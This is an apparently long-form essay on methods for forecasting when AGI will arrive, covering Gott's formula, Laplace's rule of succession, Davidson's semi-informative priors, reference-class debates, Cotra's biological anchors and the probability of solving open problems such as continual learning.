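In 1996, Gott predicted with 95% confidence that the Chicago White Sox, who had last won the World Series in 1917, would win it again between 1999 and 5077. They won in 2005. Gott's formula gave them a 10% chance of winning by then. The number of teams was better evidence than the length of the drought. There were about thirty teams, and giving the White Sox a one in thirty chance each year would have put their chance of winning by 2005 at 26%.

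AI has no equivalent of a fixed number of teams, but Alexander's calculation leaves out the evidence from the completed gaps between landmarks on his list. Three landmarks came in the sixteen years after deep learning, about one every five years. If the chance of a landmark is the same every year, the median wait for another is just under four years. Counting from 1967 instead gives four landmarks in 59 years and a median wait of about ten years. Both counts include advances as small as chatbots, so the wait for something as big as the transformer should be longer.

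### Laplace's rule of succession

Gott's formula needs an earlier breakthrough to count from. To apply similar reasoning directly to AGI, forecasters can count from when people started trying to build it. The usual method is the rule of succession, which the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace introduced by asking how likely the sun is to rise tomorrow if all you know is that it has risen on each of the last *N* days.

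Laplace assumed that the chance is the same each day and that, to begin with, every value between 0 and 1 is equally likely. The same reasoning works for failures. Averaged over all those values, the chance of *n* failures in a row is 1/(*n* + 1), and the chance of *n* + 1 in a row is 1/(*n* + 2). Dividing the second figure by the first gives the chance that the next attempt also fails, (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2), so the chance that it succeeds is 1/(*n* + 2). This is as if you had seen one success and one failure before you started counting.

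In a report for the foundation Open Philanthropy, Tom Davidson applied this approach to AGI, which he defined as programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost. He counted each year as a failed attempt to build it, starting from 1956, when a workshop at Dartmouth College launched the field. Laplace's rule then gives about a 20% chance of AGI between 2021 and 2036.

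Davidson (2021), in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, rejects this figure because the rule implies an implausibly high chance of early success. Researchers would have had a 50% chance of building AGI in their first year and a 91% chance in their first ten. The result also depends on what counts as an attempt. With one attempt every two years, the chance for the first decade falls to 83%, and with one a month it rises to 99%.

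### Davidson's semi-informative priors

Davidson's solution was to choose a more sensible chance of success for the first year, which he called the first-trial probability. Write it as 1/*k*. In the version he preferred, the chance of success after *n* failures is 1/(*k* + *n*), so it falls slowly if *k* is large. Multiplying the chances of failure for the next *m* years cancels almost everything, and the chance of at least one success is

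*m* / (*k* − 1 + *n* + *m*)

If the first-trial probability is 1/300 and the 65 years from 1956 to 2020 count as failed trials, the chance of success in the 16 years after 2020 is 16/(299 + 65 + 16), or about 4%. A first-trial probability of 1/2 gives Laplace's rule and a chance of 16/(1 + 65 + 16), or about 20%.

This is Gott's formula with *k* − 1 + *n* in place of *T*. Davidson in effect adds *k* − 1 imaginary years of failure to the real years, to represent what people knew about ambitious research before AI began. With *k* at 300, the 299 imaginary years count for much more than the 65 real ones, which is why he says the failure to build AGI so far is only weak evidence against building it soon.

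The table shows his figures for 2036, along with figures for the end of 2032 calculated with the same formula, assuming that AGI by his definition doesn't arrive in 2026.

| First-trial probability | AGI in 2021–2036 | AGI in 2027–2032 |
|---|---|---|
| 1/2 (Laplace) | 20% | 8% |
| 1/100 | 9% | 3% |
| 1/300 | 4% | 1.6% |
| 1/1,000 | 1.5% | 0.6% |
| 1/3,000 | 0.5% | 0.2% |

Davidson thought it would be hard to justify a first-trial probability below 1/3,000. Even 1/3,000 gives a 0.2% chance of AGI by the end of 2032, twice Bouchard's limit of 0.1%, though Bouchard's definition of AGI is more demanding.

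To choose the first-trial probability, Davidson looked at four reference classes. He considered all four arguments fairly weak.

| Reference class | First-trial probability | How informative he found it |
|---|---|---|
| Ambitious technologies that a serious scientific field is trying to build | 1/300 (cautious) to 1/50 (optimistic) | Most |
| Inventions that transform work and society | Below 1/130 | Somewhat |
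| High-impact technologies that scientists were trying to build in 2020 | Below 1/100, or perhaps 1/300 | Weakly |
| Notable mathematical conjectures | About 1/170 | Least |

For ambitious technologies, he listed eleven successes, which took a median of 75 years. Because the list leaves out failures, his cautious estimate was only a 25% chance of success in the first century of work. He checked the formula against technologies that scientists were pursuing in 2020. If it gave each of them a high chance, it would predict more world-changing inventions per decade than anyone expects. He settled on a range of 1/1,000 to 1/100, with 1/300 as his best guess.

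### Counting research instead of years

A year in which thousands of people work on AI has a better chance of success than one in which a few dozen do, so Davidson also defined an attempt as a 1% increase in the total AI research done so far. A field that grows at a steady percentage rate makes the same number of these attempts every year, and a faster-growing field makes more.

American research as a whole had grown by about 4.3% a year, and he estimated that AI research was growing by about 11%. A year of AI research therefore counted as roughly two and a half times as many attempts as a year in a typical field. In the formula, the 65 past years become about 161 and the next 16 become about 40. The chance of AGI by 2036 is then 40/(299 + 161 + 40), or 8%, twice the original figure.

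He also tried defining an attempt as a 1% increase in the compute behind the largest training run. This gave the highest results because he expected compute to grow fast. His last column assumes that serious attempts began only in 2000, when computers about as powerful as the brain first became affordable, which leaves fewer failures to count.

| What counts as an attempt | Low | Central | High | High, starting in 2000 |
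|---|---|---|---|---|
| A calendar year | 1% | 4% | 9% | 12% |
| 1% more research | 2% | 8% | 15% | 25% |
| 1% more compute | 2% | 15% | 22% | 28% |

Davidson combined these approaches, assumed a 10% chance that AGI is impossible, and estimated an 8% chance of AGI by 2036 and a 20% chance by 2100. Other inputs he found plausible gave estimates from 1% to 18% for 2036.

Compute has since grown faster than in his cautious scenario, where the largest training run would grow about 2,000-fold from GPT-3's by 2036, to around 6 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations. GPT-6 Astra's run, roughly estimated at 9 × 10<sup>26</sup>, probably came close to that or passed it in 2026. Developers may therefore have made sixteen years' worth of these attempts in less than six years.

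### Objections to the model

The result depends mostly on the choice of reference class, and Davidson's reviewers proposed others. One was ancient ambitions, such as immortality, teleportation and turning lead into gold cheaply. Another was the time from the first conception of a technology to a working version, as with computers from Babbage to Turing. Davidson didn't work out what first-trial probabilities these would give, but a class full of things nobody has achieved would presumably give a very low one.

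In his *Review of “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2020), the economist Robin Hanson complained about a lack of clarity, contrasting papers that set out their assumptions at the start with ones that make readers dig for them. Another reviewer disliked using a single probability for something so uncertain. A coin you know is fair and a coin you know nothing about both get 50%, but you might bet on them differently. The same reviewer also worried about how the chances change over time. If AGI takes three breakthroughs in a row, for example, a forecaster has to recalculate the chances after each one.

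Davidson tried versions of his model in which AGI requires several separate achievements. When he held the chance of success in the first century fixed, these versions gave slightly higher probabilities for 2036, because they moved probability out of the early years, when nobody could have finished all the steps. The probability falls only if the forecaster also assumes that several steps remain, and Davidson deliberately kept such judgments out of the model.

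The model's biggest weakness is that it uses no evidence about what AI can do, only the fact that AGI hasn't arrived. In 2021, Davidson thought this made its near-term forecasts too high, since the best systems were nowhere near AGI. By late 2026, the same omission probably makes them too low, because the model counts 2026 as just another year without AGI and leaves out GPT-6 and agents that can finish a week's work.

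Epoch AI compared Davidson's model with several others and found that outside-view models generally gave later dates than models built on details such as compute. One of the outside-view models counts breakthroughs, as Alexander does. It fits a straight line to the running total of discoveries since 1945 that were at least as important as the LSTM, a network design popular before the transformer. It then estimates what fraction of the necessary discoveries people have already made. It gave an 8% chance of AGI by 2050. Alexander's calculation gives much earlier dates largely because it assumes one more discovery is enough.

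### How long mathematical conjectures stay open

Davidson's figure for mathematics had the best data behind it. In 2014, the research group AI Impacts collected conjectures mentioned on Wikipedia and recorded when mathematicians had proposed and resolved each one, and it updated the list in 2020. To estimate how long conjectures take to resolve, the researchers used a standard method from medical statistics that also counts the years unsolved conjectures have been open so far. Averaging only the solved conjectures would give too short a time, because it would leave out the hardest ones.

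In *Resolutions of mathematical conjectures over time*, Bergal reports that the share of conjectures still open halves about every 117 years, which means an open conjecture has about a 1 in 170 chance of being resolved each year. The halving time stays roughly the same at every age, so a conjecture that has been open for two centuries is about as likely to be resolved next year as a new one. Under Lindy's law, the older conjecture should be much less likely to be resolved.

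Bergal warns that the list is biased. People may be more likely to remember an old conjecture if somebody solved it, and a conjecture can become famous because it is hard. The rate stopped being a good guide in 2026, when AI began to solve open problems in batches. On one day in August, OpenAI announced ten advances by its AI, Astra, including three solutions to problems posed by Paul Erdős (Quanta Magazine, 2026).

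### Constant, falling and rising hazard rates

These methods disagree mainly about the hazard rate, the chance that the breakthrough comes in the next year if it hasn't come yet. A constant rate makes sense when people know roughly how hard a problem is and keep working on it at the same pace, because they then learn nothing new from another year of failure.

A falling rate makes sense when forecasters don't know how hard a problem is. Suppose half of all problems are easy, with a 20% chance of being solved each year, and half are hard, with a 1% chance. A new problem has a 10.5% chance of being solved in its first year. After ten years, about 11% of the easy problems and 90% of the hard ones are still open, so a problem that has lasted that long is probably hard, and its chance for the next year is only 3%. The chance falls because each failure is evidence that the problem is hard, not because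 the problem has become harder. Davidson gives an extreme example: it may be reasonable to start with a 1 in 300 chance of AGI each year, but not to keep that figure after 10,000 years of failure.

Under Gott's formula, the chance of another breakthrough like the transformer within the next year falls from 1 in 10 after nine years without one to 1 in 19 after eighteen.

Both patterns can be wrong when research effort is growing. Gott's argument applies equally well to an amount of research and to a number of years. If AI research grows by 11.4% a year, as the number of published papers did for two decades, researchers will do as much work in the next four and a half years as they did in the nine years after the transformer. The median wait for another breakthrough like the transformer is then four and a half years instead of nine, with a 25% chance that it takes less than two years.

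Alexander treats Lindy's law as an upper bound partly because AI has grown much faster than most fields. He acknowledges that ideas may get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, but says that fields usually grow fast enough to keep the time between advances about constant. Given AI's faster growth, he expects its advances to come sooner, especially once AI does some of the research.

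But the shorter wait depends on each hour of research being as productive as the last. Davidson instead assumes that each 1% increase in total research has the same chance of success, so each attempt takes more work than the one before. Under that assumption, if AI research keeps growing at the same percentage rate, the number of attempts per year stays constant and the median wait goes back to nine years. The wait gets shorter only if growth speeds up. If growth slows after 2030 because companies run short of money, chips or electricity, the wait gets longer and Lindy's law is no longer an upper bound.

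Alexander's final argument gives another reason to doubt the nine-year figure. He thinks AI companies won't risk a new paradigm while bigger language models keep getting better. If progress stalled, he expects they would spend a few confused months trying proposals they already had, then carry on from where language models had stopped. In that case, the nine years since the transformer measure how long the old approach has kept working, not how hard it is to find a new one. The hazard rate would stay low until the stall and then jump. But this requires one of the existing proposals to work, and nobody can tell from the dates of past breakthroughs whether one will.

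## Which past cases should AI be compared with?

Davidson's forecast depended mostly on which past inventions he compared AGI with, and every forecast based on past intervals involves a similar choice. Psychologists and planners developed the method of comparing with past cases to predict how long ordinary projects take and what they cost, and it has a good record there.

In the 1970s, the psychologist Daniel Kahneman was on a team in Israel writing a high-school course on decision-making. He asked everyone how long the work would take, and the answers ranged from 18 to 30 months. He then asked the team's expert on curriculum design how similar teams had done. The expert, whose own estimate had been in the same range, recalled that about 40% had never finished and that the rest had taken seven to ten years. Kahneman's team ended up taking eight years.

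### Late courses and expensive railways

Kahneman and Amos Tversky called this mistake the planning fallacy. They argued in 1979 that planners picture the steps of their own project and neglect how similar projects turned out. Each possible cause of delay may be unlikely, but there are many of them. If a project has twenty independent steps and each has a 95% chance of going to plan, the chance that they all do is 0.95<sup>20</sup>, or about 36%.

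Kahneman and Tversky proposed starting from the average for similar cases and moving toward the expert's guess only as far as the expert's accuracy justifies. Suppose an editor expects a book to sell 12,000 copies, similar books sell 4,000 on average, and the editor correctly picks which of two books will sell better 80% of the time. They convert that 80% into a correlation of 0.6, so the corrected forecast is 4,000 + 0.6 × (12,000 − 4,000), or 8,800 copies. If the editor did no better than chance, the forecast would be 4,000.

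Bent Flyvbjerg, a Danish economic geographer, applied the idea to infrastructure. In 2002, he and two colleagues compared the planned and actual costs of 258 transport projects in twenty countries. Rail projects had cost 45% more than planned on average, bridges and tunnels 34% more, and roads 20% more. About nine in ten projects had gone over budget, and the estimates hadn't improved in seventy years. Flyvbjerg blamed both optimism and deliberate lowballing, since planners who quote a low price are more likely to win approval.

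The British government began using such figures in 2004. Its guidance told rail planners to add 40% to their estimate for an even chance of staying within budget, or 57% to cut the risk of an overrun to one in five. For a planned tram line in Edinburgh with a base estimate of £255 million, that meant budgeting £357 million or £400 million.

Planners can use past railways to forecast overruns on a new one because dozens have been finished, the projects are much alike, and the causes of overruns have hardly changed. Forecasters of AGI have no undisputed finished case to use, and the methods, budgets and number of researchers in AI change every few years.

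### One event, many classes

Even with railways, planners have to choose which past projects to use for comparison. A railway tunnel could be grouped with rail projects, which ran 45% over budget, or with bridges and tunnels, which ran 34% over. The overrun figures don't show which group to use.

Philosophers call this the reference-class problem. In the nineteenth century, the logician John Venn illustrated it by asking how likely John Smith, a fifty-year-old Englishman with tuberculosis, was to live to 61. Fifty-year-old Englishmen and people with tuberculosis survive to that age at different rates, and Smith belongs to both groups. Hans Reichenbach later recommended using the narrowest class with reliable statistics. But two equally narrow classes can have different survival rates, and the narrowest class contains only Smith, so it has no past deaths from which to estimate a rate.

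In *The reference class problem is your problem too* (2007), the philosopher Alan Hájek argued that the reference class problem, which is obvious when probability is defined as a frequency, also arises under other definitions. If probability is a share of equally possible outcomes, someone has to decide which outcomes to count. If it measures how strongly evidence supports a claim, the answer depends on which evidence is included. If it is the tendency of a physical setup to produce a result, the same event can be the product of many setups, depending on how detailed the description is.

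Treating probability as personal belief doesn't solve the problem of choosing a class. If the only rule is that your beliefs must be consistent, you can give Smith a 1% chance or a 99% chance without making a mistake, so the theory gives you no guidance. If you add a rule that beliefs should match known frequencies, you have to choose a class again.

Hájek concluded that probabilities are always relative to some condition. For example, Smith has one probability of reaching 61 given that he is English and another given that he has tuberculosis, but he has no probability independent of any condition. This removes the puzzle about which probability is the real one, but an insurer still has to decide which to use.

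### AGI within ten years, by four comparisons

The choice of past cases matters far more for AGI than for a tunnel. The table shows the chance of AGI by the end of 2036 estimated from four kinds of past case, using Davidson's definition.

| Comparison | What happened in the past | Suggested chance by the end of 2036 |
|---|---|---|
| Ambitious technologies | Davidson's best guess was a 1 in 300 chance of success in the first year | About 3% |
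| Past predictions of AGI | Every prediction whose date has passed has failed, or is at least disputed | Close to zero |
| Successive GPT models | The length of tasks they can complete has doubled every seven months or faster | High |
| Changes in economic growth | Growth has sped up about a hundredfold twice, with farming and with industry | 0.2% to about 10% |

The 3% comes from applying Davidson's formula to the next ten years, after 71 years of failure. A forty-year career contains about 2,000 working weeks, so the GPT models would need eleven more doublings in task length to get from GPT-6 Astra's one-week tasks to career-length ones. At seven months per doubling, they would get there in early 2033. But progress between model generations is uneven, and the trend covers only the kinds of task that METR can measure.

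Failed predictions of AGI are weak evidence that it is still far off. Herbert Simon, a founder of the field, wrote in 1965 that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. Until AGI arrives, every such prediction whose date has passed must be wrong, so a skeptic could cite the same perfect record of failure one year before AGI as fifty years before it. The record does show that people are bad at predicting when AI will advance, but that is a reason to be less certain both that AGI is near and that it is far off.

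The growth comparison gives two answers, depending on whether the gaps between past changes are measured in years or in economic growth. The world economy has shifted to much faster growth twice in roughly 10,000 years, or once in 500 decades, which suggests a 0.2% chance per decade. Robin Hanson measured growth instead and found that the economy had grown by a factor of a few hundred in each era before the next one began, which weakly suggested that another change was due within a century. Spread evenly over the century, that comes to about 10% per decade. AGI is an obvious candidate for causing such a change, but the two aren't the same event.

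People have found many other patterns in history. *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) describes how the American historian Henry Adams extrapolated from the doubling of coal extraction to a general law of acceleration. In 1909 he predicted that technological progress would become "a straight line to infinity" by 2025. Ray Kurzweil, an inventor and futurist, accepts that each technology levels off but argues that the succession of technologies speeds up exponentially, a pattern he traces back to the Big Bang. Fisher and Severini conclude that disputes over whether AI will transform society are mostly about how history works. The table partly supports them, since people who agree on everything GPT-6 can do could still choose different rows.

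### The argument over "the outside view"

Someone could call any of the four rows "the outside view". In *Taboo "Outside View"*, Kokotajlo objected that people use the phrase to give weak methods the good reputation of reference classes. He had heard it used for several other things, including averaging methods by intuition, gut feelings about what is rare and correcting a suspected bias. For example, someone might move their AGI forecast later because AI safety circles attract people who expect AGI soon. That person has chosen the size of the correction by intuition and hasn't looked for biases in the other direction. Kokotajlo guessed that only about a fifth of uses involved an actual reference class.

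Kokotajlo also quoted someone who argued that forecasters must rely on the outside view because nobody has ever seen an AGI takeoff, the rapid changes that might follow AGI. He thought this was exactly backwards, since an outside view would need past takeoffs to be useful.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk, replied with a stricter rule. If a new case differs from past cases more than they differ from one another, comparing them is only an analogy. In the experiments that made the outside view famous, the new cases were of the same kind as the old ones, such as predicting how late you will finish your Christmas shopping this year from how late you finished in past years. Another reader answered that even this takes judgment, because you have to decide whether to count the last ten years or your whole adult life.

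Ben Garfinkel, a researcher at Oxford, defended the term. He thought most of the methods on Kokotajlo's list were still statistical reasoning, because they don't rely on a theory of how the thing in question works. Deferring to experts, for instance, makes sense because experts are usually right about their own subject. If a stranger hands you a flyer about a secret cancer cure made of entangled particles, you can reject the claim without knowing any physics, because weird claims on flyers are nearly always false. Garfinkel admitted that averaging several methods didn't fit his definition.

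Garfinkel also thought that intellectuals tend to neglect this kind of reasoning because a detailed causal argument is more satisfying and shows off what they know. His example was an argument that AI had recently become about as intelligent as an insect, just as computers reached the power of an insect's brain, so human-level AI should arrive when computers reach the power of a human brain. He pointed out that the roboticist Hans Moravec had thought much the same about insects a generation earlier, and that in 1998 the philosopher Nick Bostrom had dated insect-level AI to the 1970s. Because clever people had been getting this impression for decades, Garfinkel considered it weak evidence that AGI was near. He thought some people in effective altruism, the movement he and Kokotajlo were writing for, relied too much on such comparisons and others too little, and he wasn't sure which was worse.

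Kokotajlo and Garfinkel disagreed less than it seems. Kokotajlo liked reference classes and wanted people to name the one they were using, while Garfinkel would have settled for people saying "an outside view" instead of "the outside view". One reviewer of *Taboo "Outside View"* agreed that calling Hanson's growth comparison the outside view made it sound stronger than it was. Another objected that people also misuse "truth" and "capitalism", and that misuse isn't a reason to give up a word.

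Oxford researcher Stuart Armstrong argued in *The Outside View isn't magic* (2017) that the planning fallacy is an unusually favorable example for the outside view, because it is fairly obvious which projects are similar. In other cases, forecasters need some theory of what matters before they can choose a reference class, so an outside view can't replace an inside one.

Luke Muehlhauser, then head of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, suggested in 2013 that forecasters combine several models instead of arguing over the one right reference class. This protects them from relying entirely on a bad comparison, but they still have to choose the weights. Suppose a forecaster gets a 3% chance from ambitious technologies, 10% from economic growth, and 70% from their reading of the GPT trend. Equal weights give about 28%. Putting 80% of the weight on ambitious technologies and 10% on each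 of the others gives about 10%.

### Biological anchors

The best-known attempt to combine models in this way is Cotra's *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020), which was also on both of Kokotajlo's lists, as an outside view and as an inside view. Cotra tried to predict when developers could afford to train a transformative AI (TAI), one with at least as much impact as the Industrial Revolution. She estimated how much computation the training would take with 2020 algorithms, using human brains and evolution as comparison points, or anchors.

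Cotra's lifetime anchor is the computation a brain does while growing up. At 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second for a billion seconds, or about 32 years, that comes to 10<sup>24</sup> operations. She multiplied this by a thousand, partly because AI models need far more data than people do. GPT-3 was trained on about a hundred lifetimes' worth of text. She then lowered the probability she gave to totals that companies could already afford, since they would probably have built such an AI if it were that cheap.

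The evolution anchor is the computation done by all nervous systems since the first neurons. Cotra assumed that the average ancestor was about as capable as a nematode, a tiny worm whose nervous system does about 10<sup>4</sup> operations a second. With 10<sup>21</sup> creatures alive at any time over 10<sup>16</sup> seconds, the total is 10<sup>41</sup> operations.

Three more anchors start from a model that does ten times as much computation per second as a brain. To get the total computation, Cotra multiplied this rate by the number of training examples and by the length of each, which she called the effective horizon. This is how much experience it takes to tell whether a change has made the model better or worse, so it differs from METR's task time horizon. Her middle estimate corresponds to roughly 10<sup>14</sup> examples of about nine hours each. The genome anchor is similar, but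 its model has only as many parameters as the human genome has bytes, so it needs far fewer examples.

The weights below are Cotra's, and most of the medians come from a summary by Epoch AI.

| Anchor | Median operations needed with 2020 algorithms | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 10<sup>28</sup> | 5% |
| Short horizon (seconds to minutes) | 10<sup>32</sup> | 20% |
| Genome | 10<sup>33</sup> | 10% |
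| Medium horizon (minutes to days) | 3 × 10<sup>34</sup> | 30% |
| Long horizon (weeks to decades) | 10<sup>37</sup> | 15% |
| Evolution | 10<sup>41</sup> | 10% |
| More than any anchor | – | 10% |

Cotra combined these with forecasts of spending, chip prices and better algorithms, and settled on a median date of 2050. The model gave a 10% chance by 2031.

### Yudkowsky's objection

Yudkowsky (2021) argued in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* that brains can't provide a base rate because AI uses computation too differently. A brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody would predict that AGI will arrive once computers can draw 20 watts. We know enough about how brains and chips use energy to see that the comparison is useless. In his view, comparing computation seems better only because we know less about how brains or chips turn computation into intelligence.

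He thought the date of AGI depended on the available computing power, how much people know about building minds, and how much computing power AGI needs at each level of knowledge. Forecasters could graph only the available computing power. Moravec had done so in 1988, when he estimated that a brain does 10<sup>13</sup> operations a second and predicted that supercomputers would match this by about 2010, leading to human-level AI. Those supercomputers arrived in 2008 without human-level AI.

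Yudkowsky also noted that Cotra's date was thirty years away. This fits Platt's law, a joke that people always predict strong AI thirty years from whenever they are writing. If her forecast followed that pattern, she would have given a later date had she written later.

He also objected to Cotra's assumption that better algorithms would halve the computation needed every two to three years. Applied backward, this assumption implies that researchers could have matched the AI of 2021 with the methods of 2006 and only about fifty times as much computation. He found that absurd, because in 2006 researchers could barely train networks with more than a few layers. He expected AGI to come from some method that needed less computation and that nobody had thought of yet.

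Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy, where Cotra worked, agreed with most of the criticisms he had heard but still found the method useful. He titled his post *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*. Training one enormous model is a brute-force approach, so the date when it becomes affordable is a rough upper limit on when AGI will arrive, and a cleverer approach could only bring it sooner. This is a good defense of the method, but it means that no one should have used 2050 as a best guess.

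### The parameter that went wrong

In February 2026, Scott Alexander's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* reviewed Cotra's forecast. By then, most forecasts fell between the late 2020s and the 2040s, and 2050 looked much too late. Cotra had moved her median to 2040 in 2022. Alexander found that she had been close on spending and chip prices. Her biggest error was about algorithms, which she expected to become about 30% more efficient each year. Epoch AI put the actual figure at about 200%.

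The growth rate matters so much because the anchors are many orders of magnitude away. After 2025, Cotra expected spending to double every two years, chip prices to halve every two and a half, and algorithms to double in efficiency at about the same pace. Together these multiply effective compute by 2<sup>0.5 + 0.4 + 0.4</sup>, or about 2.5, each year, so each order of magnitude takes two and a half years. By the figures in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, effective compute actually grew 10.7-fold a year, or an order of magnitude in just under a year. Crossing the thirteen orders of magnitude between the lifetime and evolution anchors would take 33 years at the first rate but only 13 at the second.

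Algorithms that improve threefold a year for six years make each operation about 730 times as useful as in 2020. If GPT-6 Astra's training took 9 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations, a very rough estimate, that is equivalent to about 7 × 10<sup>29</sup> operations with 2020 algorithms. This is well above the lifetime anchor but only about 1/150 of the short-horizon anchor. If this 2020-equivalent compute grows 10.7-fold a year, developers would reach the short-horizon anchor in late 2028 and the medium-horizon anchor, which Cotra thought most likely, in early 2031. When the forecaster John Crox put Epoch AI's figures into Davidson's later version of the model, the result was 2030.

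Cotra's estimate of algorithmic progress was itself a base rate from a poorly chosen reference class. It came mainly from one study of six image-recognition programs, which found that the computation needed to match AlexNet had halved every 16 months between 2012 and 2019, an improvement of 68% a year. Cotra lowered this rate because she expected faster progress on a narrow, well-defined task than toward transformative AI. Later research found that efficiency improves much more slowly on easy tasks than on hard ones, and by 2019 matching AlexNet was easy. Even without her adjustment, the rate would have been far too low. She had warned that she spent less time on this part of the model than on any other.

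Alexander reported in *Open Thread 422* that a reader, David Schneider-Joseph, had found another questionable comparison. Cotra had estimated how much worse the algorithms of 2020 were than the brain by comparing human inventions with their natural counterparts, such as dialysis machines with kidneys and solar panels with leaves. Most of these comparisons would have given about the same answer twenty years earlier or later, so they contained almost no information about the algorithms of 2020.

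Alexander thought the anchors had held up well. The highest and lowest nearly cancel out, and keeping only the most plausible one, a human brain with a horizon of hours to days, barely changes the result. But that doesn't show the plausible anchor is right. Absurd estimates can cancel out too, and a method that produces them gives us some reason to doubt its other estimates. Alexander also compared Cotra's date with forecasts made in 2026, because there was no agreed date for the arrival of AGI. We can't yet check her anchors, although we can already check her estimate of algorithmic progress.

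Yudkowsky was right that the model underestimated the gains from better methods. He also expected a new paradigm to make the calculation irrelevant, but Alexander argued that this hadn't happened. Reasoning models changed how developers use computation, but they are still language models.

### What makes one comparison better than another

A class is easier to defend if its members share whatever causes the outcome. Railways run over budget because of optimistic planners and political pressure, and the next railway will have both. Brains and AI models both do a lot of computation, but that doesn't show that the same amount produces the same ability, which is what Cotra needed to know. Forecasters can check for this problem quickly, as Yudkowsky did with 20 watts, by swapping in another feature that the cases share. If the same reasoning then gives a silly result, they need a reason to think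 that the original feature matters.

Schneider-Joseph's objection suggests checking whether a comparison would have given a different answer in a different year. Comparing AI with past failed AI predictions does badly on this test, because it gives the same answer every year until AGI arrives. Comparing AI with other ambitious technologies does only slightly better, because Davidson's estimate changes very slowly.

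Forecasters can update the GPT trend with new evidence and test it on cases they already know. Starting from GPT-5's time horizon of 214 minutes, a doubling every seven months predicts that models would reach a 40-hour work week after about two years. GPT-6 Astra reached it after roughly one year. That is a large error for such a short forecast, but forecasters can see it. A forecaster who relies on two changes in economic growth can't set one aside to test the pattern, because only one case would be left to base it on.

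It also helps to fix the class before calculating the answer, and to allow for failures, as Davidson did.

By these standards, different classes suit different parts of the question. A new data center is a construction project, so Flyvbjerg's method should work well for its cost and opening date. METR's trend is a reasonable guide to next year's programming tasks. A forecaster can't use either to estimate how long it will take to solve a problem that nobody yet knows how to solve. For that, the closest match is probably Davidson's ambitious technologies, despite their faults. Their weight in a forecast should depend on how many such problems remain between today's models and AGI.

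## What does a dated forecast imply about unsolved problems?

If AGI requires solving some problem, such as continual learning, the chance of AGI by a certain date can't be higher than the chance of solving that problem by then.

AGI might also arrive without the solution. For example, a model that takes good notes might do well enough without ever updating its parameters. A forecaster who thinks this is possible can subtract it:

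chance of a solution by 2032 ≥ chance of AGI by 2032 − chance of AGI by 2032 without a solution

Someone who gives a 50% chance of AGI by 2032, including a 10% chance that it arrives without continual learning, must give at least a 40% chance that continual learning is solved by 2032.

The 10% is the chance that AGI arrives and the problem is still open. A forecaster might instead mean that AGI would have a 10% chance if the problem stayed open. In that case, continual learning must have at least a 44% chance of being solved, because 44% plus a tenth of the remaining 56% is about 50%.

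Both figures are minimums, and they are enough only if a solution by 2032 is certain to lead to AGI by 2032. If the chance that it does is 80%, the 40% minimum rises to 50%.

How much to subtract depends on the definition of AGI. Bouchard's definition includes learning from few examples, so there is nothing to subtract for that problem. OpenAI's definition is about how well a system works, so an AI that worked around the problem would still count. Two people who both give AGI a 50% chance by 2032 but define it differently may therefore be committed to quite different beliefs about the same problem.

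### Which belief should give way?

A forecast about an unsolved problem can also limit a forecast about AGI. A researcher who gives a 20% chance that continual learning is solved by 2032, and a 10% chance that AGI arrives by then without it, can't give AGI by 2032 more than a 30% chance.

Suppose a forecaster gives 50% to AGI, 20% to continual learning and 10% to AGI without it. These estimates contradict one another, but the contradiction alone doesn't show which one is wrong. The forecaster could lower the first to 30%, raise the second to 40% or raise the third to 30%. The one to change is the one with the weakest evidence. If the 50% comes from extending METR's trend and the 20% comes from years of work on continual learning, the 50% should probably fall. Someone who has studied the trend closely and only has a hunch about continual learning should probably keep the 50% and raise the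 20%.

It helps to turn the forecasts into yearly rates. If the chance of success over *n* years is *p* and the hazard rate is constant, the rate is

1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>1/*n*</sup>

A 50% chance within seven years is equivalent to a constant chance of about 9.4% a year, and a 40% chance to about 7%. In Bergal's data, the average open mathematical conjecture had a 1 in 170 chance of being resolved each year. A forecaster who gives continual learning 7% a year is therefore saying it is about twelve times as likely to be solved in a given year as the average conjecture. That may well be right, since AI companies can put far more people and money into it than mathematicians put into most conjectures, but the forecaster should have a reason of this kind.

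The rates also show what happens when someone repeats a forecast while the deadline gets closer.

| Years left | Yearly rate for a 50% chance of AGI | Yearly rate for a 40% chance of a solution |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 9.4% | 7.0% |
| 6 | 10.9% | 8.2% |
| 4 | 15.9% | 12.0% |
| 2 | 29.3% | 22.5% |
| 1 | 50% | 40% |

Someone who in late 2025 gave a 50% chance of AGI by the end of 2032, and still does in late 2028, will have raised the implied yearly rate from 9.4% to 15.9%. This is reasonable if something happened in between to make AGI look closer, but otherwise the forecast should have fallen.

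The solution also has to come early enough for developers to use it. If they need two years to build it into a working AGI, the 40% chance applies to finding the solution by the end of 2030. That was four years away in December 2026, so the rate is 12% a year instead of 8%.

### Six problems at once

Most people who think AGI is far off believe it needs several new ideas. A list posted on an online forum names six unsolved problems:

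- **Hierarchical planning:** breaking a task into smaller tasks, and those into smaller ones still. Making a sandwich includes getting the bread, which includes walking to the kitchen, which may include stepping over the cat.
- **Continual learning:** acquiring lasting knowledge and skills after the initial training.
- **Learning from video:** working out how the world behaves by watching it. Video has no equivalent of words for a model to predict, and a single pixel means almost nothing.
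- **Data efficiency:** learning from a few examples. AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for the video game StarCraft II, started by imitating 971,000 human games. At ten minutes each, that is eighteen years of continuous play.
- **Generalization:** coping with things unlike anything in the training data.
- **Reliability:** getting a task right almost every time.

Suppose AGI needs solutions to all six problems, and each has a 70% chance of being solved by 2032. If the problems are independent, the chance of solving all six by then is 0.7<sup>6</sup>, or about 12%. If one idea would solve them all, so that either all six are solved or none are, the chance is 70%. The chance could be lower than 12% if the problems need the same researchers, so that progress on one slows progress on another.

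The truth is probably in between. Suppose there is a 50% chance that deep learning can handle this kind of problem. If it can, each of the six has a 95% chance of being solved by 2032, and if it can't, each has a 45% chance. Each problem still has a 70% chance overall, but the chance of solving all six is 37%, three times the figure for independent problems. Each success is evidence that deep learning can handle such problems, so once researchers have solved five, the chance that they solve the last one is 94%.

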